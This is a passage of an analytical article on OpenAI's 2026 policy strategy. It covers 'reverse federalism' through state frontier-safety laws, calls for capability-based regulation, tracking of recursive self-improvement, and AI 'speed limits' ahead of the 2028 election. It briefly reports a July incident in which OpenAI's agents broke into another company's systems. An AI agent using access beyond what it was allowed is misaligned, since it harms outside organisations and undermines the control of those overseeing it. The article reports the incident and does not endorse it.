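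The section on frontier safety was the most specific. OpenAI asked Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI, to evaluate the most capable models and build a system of independent assessors. It also wanted the center to watch for progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors without human help.

### Reverse federalism

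Because Congress was deadlocked, OpenAI tried to get its national standard through the states. In May, Lehane described the strategy to Politico as "reverse federalism". OpenAI would persuade several large states to pass nearly identical laws on frontier safety, companies would follow those laws everywhere, and Congress could later write them into federal law.

California and New York had already passed similar laws in late 2025, with input from OpenAI. Both require developers of advanced models to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but neither imposes very large penalties or much new liability. In May OpenAI endorsed a third bill, Illinois's SB 315, which adds mandatory outside audits. Lehane said he had worked particularly through governors, who worry about losing AI business. A spokesperson for California governor Gavin Newsom called any suggestion that one interested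 party had engineered his decisions "a slap in the face" to the many people who had worked on the state's laws.

The strategy reversed OpenAI's earlier approach. In March 2025 OpenAI had asked the White House to preempt state laws, and later that year Leading the Future and its nonprofit arm ran a $10 million campaign for preemption. By June 2026 OpenAI wanted preemption only for frontier safety, and only after Congress had passed its own rules. That would still allow state laws on chatbots and children, which in January Lehane had wanted to fold into a single national standard.

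Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed over his work on California's law, accused the company of weakening both that law and New York's. If every state copies a weak law and Congress then adopts it as the only one allowed, reverse federalism would leave the country with weak rules that no state could strengthen. But the Illinois bill surprised Calvin, who had expected OpenAI to push for a copy of the other two laws, without audits. He told Politico that the company's support for the bill looked like "a deliberate reset". OpenAI had previously supported a different Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, but withdrew its support after employees objected, according to Transformer.

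Lehane's model for the strategy, data privacy, gives another reason to doubt it. Technology companies got many states to pass nearly identical privacy laws, but Congress never passed a federal one. Privacy advocates also saw the state laws as gifts to the industry because individuals could not sue under them.

Republican leaders had wanted to override state AI laws directly. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC in July that doing so would be "the foundation of anything we do". With Democrats in control of the new Congress, a bill to override state laws has little chance unless it also contains real requirements. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing".

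### The September call for mandatory safety rules

On September 9, Lehane asked for mandatory national regulation based on what a model can do. He wanted:

- common tests and independent assessments for the most capable models;
- stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents;
- shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement;
- prompt notice to any organization whose security a model has broken through during development or testing.

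The rules would apply to a handful of well-funded laboratories, not to startups or researchers working far from the frontier. Lehane also announced OpenAI's support for four California bills, including SB 1119. The other three would set up oversight of AI assessors and auditors and require makers of synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards. He said OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four.

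The largest change from January concerned the pace of AI development. In January, Lehane had told candidates to reject people who would slow or stop AI. In September, he wanted governments and companies to agree on the conditions for slowing or halting AI work, and he accepted that this could delay more capable models. Three days later, Amodei also called for a more moderate pace. Hendrix reports that Trump rejected a slowdown but said guardrails were possible.

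### Why frontier safety moved to the top

Lehane's explanation is that the technology changed. He pointed to the abilities of OpenAI's new Astra model, to evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, and to an essay in which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged "extreme caution". By then, OpenAI's agents could do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days.

He did not list the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, but his request for prompt notice of such break-ins closely matches it. Voters also knew about the incident. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) describes people in suburban New Jersey asking their representative about machines that improve themselves and take over the world.

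Barrett thinks the executives' warnings are a distraction. He objects that Altman and Amodei talk about an existential threat as though someone else should prevent it. That is a fair criticism of much of what they have said, but it applies less well to the September article, in which Lehane asked for binding rules on his own company and promised that OpenAI would stop work on systems it could not make safe. Lehane's sincerity would be easier to judge if he had endorsed a particular bill in Congress. He wrote instead that OpenAI "expect[ed] to support" legislation that raised safety standards, and that Congress should act before it adjourned.

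The order of events suggests that capabilities were only part of the reason. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audits in May and put frontier safety first in June, before the July break-in. Powerful new models were already causing alarm in the spring, but OpenAI's own employees were also causing alarm, and the company's push for federal preemption had stalled. Calvin guessed that the company had realized "some stuff was not working".

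Researchers had gained unusual power over policy at several AI companies. In October, Fried and Mills (2026) wrote in *AI's rebellion phase* that any deal the companies made with the Trump administration or one another would also have to satisfy their top scientists. These scientists are expensive and hard to replace, so the companies have a practical reason to take their worries about safety seriously. This pressure doesn't make OpenAI's safety proposals insincere, but it may make them last longer than a response to one bad summer would, because the employees will still be there.

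### The agenda for 2028

Two days before the election, Axios published OpenAI's plans for the weeks after it. Lehane and his team had been collecting proposals since August, "some new and some repackaged", and wanted to begin work on them in the session of Congress that opened on November 9. The proposals covered data centers, economic opportunity, international cooperation, and "speed limits" for the most powerful AI. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reported that the company had also expanded its policy team by early September.

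The phrase "speed limits" is politically useful because it lets a candidate talk about controlling AI without promising to stop it, and most drivers accept speed limits. But a speed limit needs a number and someone to enforce it. Lehane told Axios that the limits would let people "always remain in control", which describes a goal rather than a rule. The September article is more helpful because it at least specifies what regulators should measure.

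In his essay on the 2028 election, Lehane asks candidates five questions. The first is how they would keep AI safe and under human control, whereas his January list started with access. According to Stanciuc, the others cover taxes, jobs and children, the cost of living, and competition with China. Lehane compares 2028 with 1932, when Franklin Roosevelt ran for president during an economic crisis, and says that voters will again want a new social contract.

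Lehane still offers a "third path", but he describes the two sides differently. In January, the accelerationists trusted the market, and the cautious side wanted to slow AI and restrict it to experts. In November, he contrasts people who want no speed limits with a "self-appointed elite" that wants to control AI. He no longer defines the side he opposes by a wish to slow AI, and he could hardly have done so after OpenAI had spent the fall arguing that development might need to slow.

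He also expects public opinion to improve as more people use AI, and notes that regular users trust it more than others do. He may be right, but the comparison does not show that use creates trust, because people who already trust AI are more likely to become regular users. Chatbot use grew quickly between 2024 and early 2026, and opinions of AI got worse over much of that time.

Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, dismissed the essay as the work of a private company promoting policies "for its own benefit". She called it "ahistorical at best and harmful at worst" in a remark to TechCrunch listed in the institute's *Press Archives*. Her point about self-interest applies equally to the January essay, and is a reason to check Lehane's claims more than to reject his questions. Her complaint about history seems fair about the New Deal. Many large companies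 fought the labor, banking and securities laws in Roosevelt's program, and Lehane does not mention that resistance when he tells candidates to follow Roosevelt's example.
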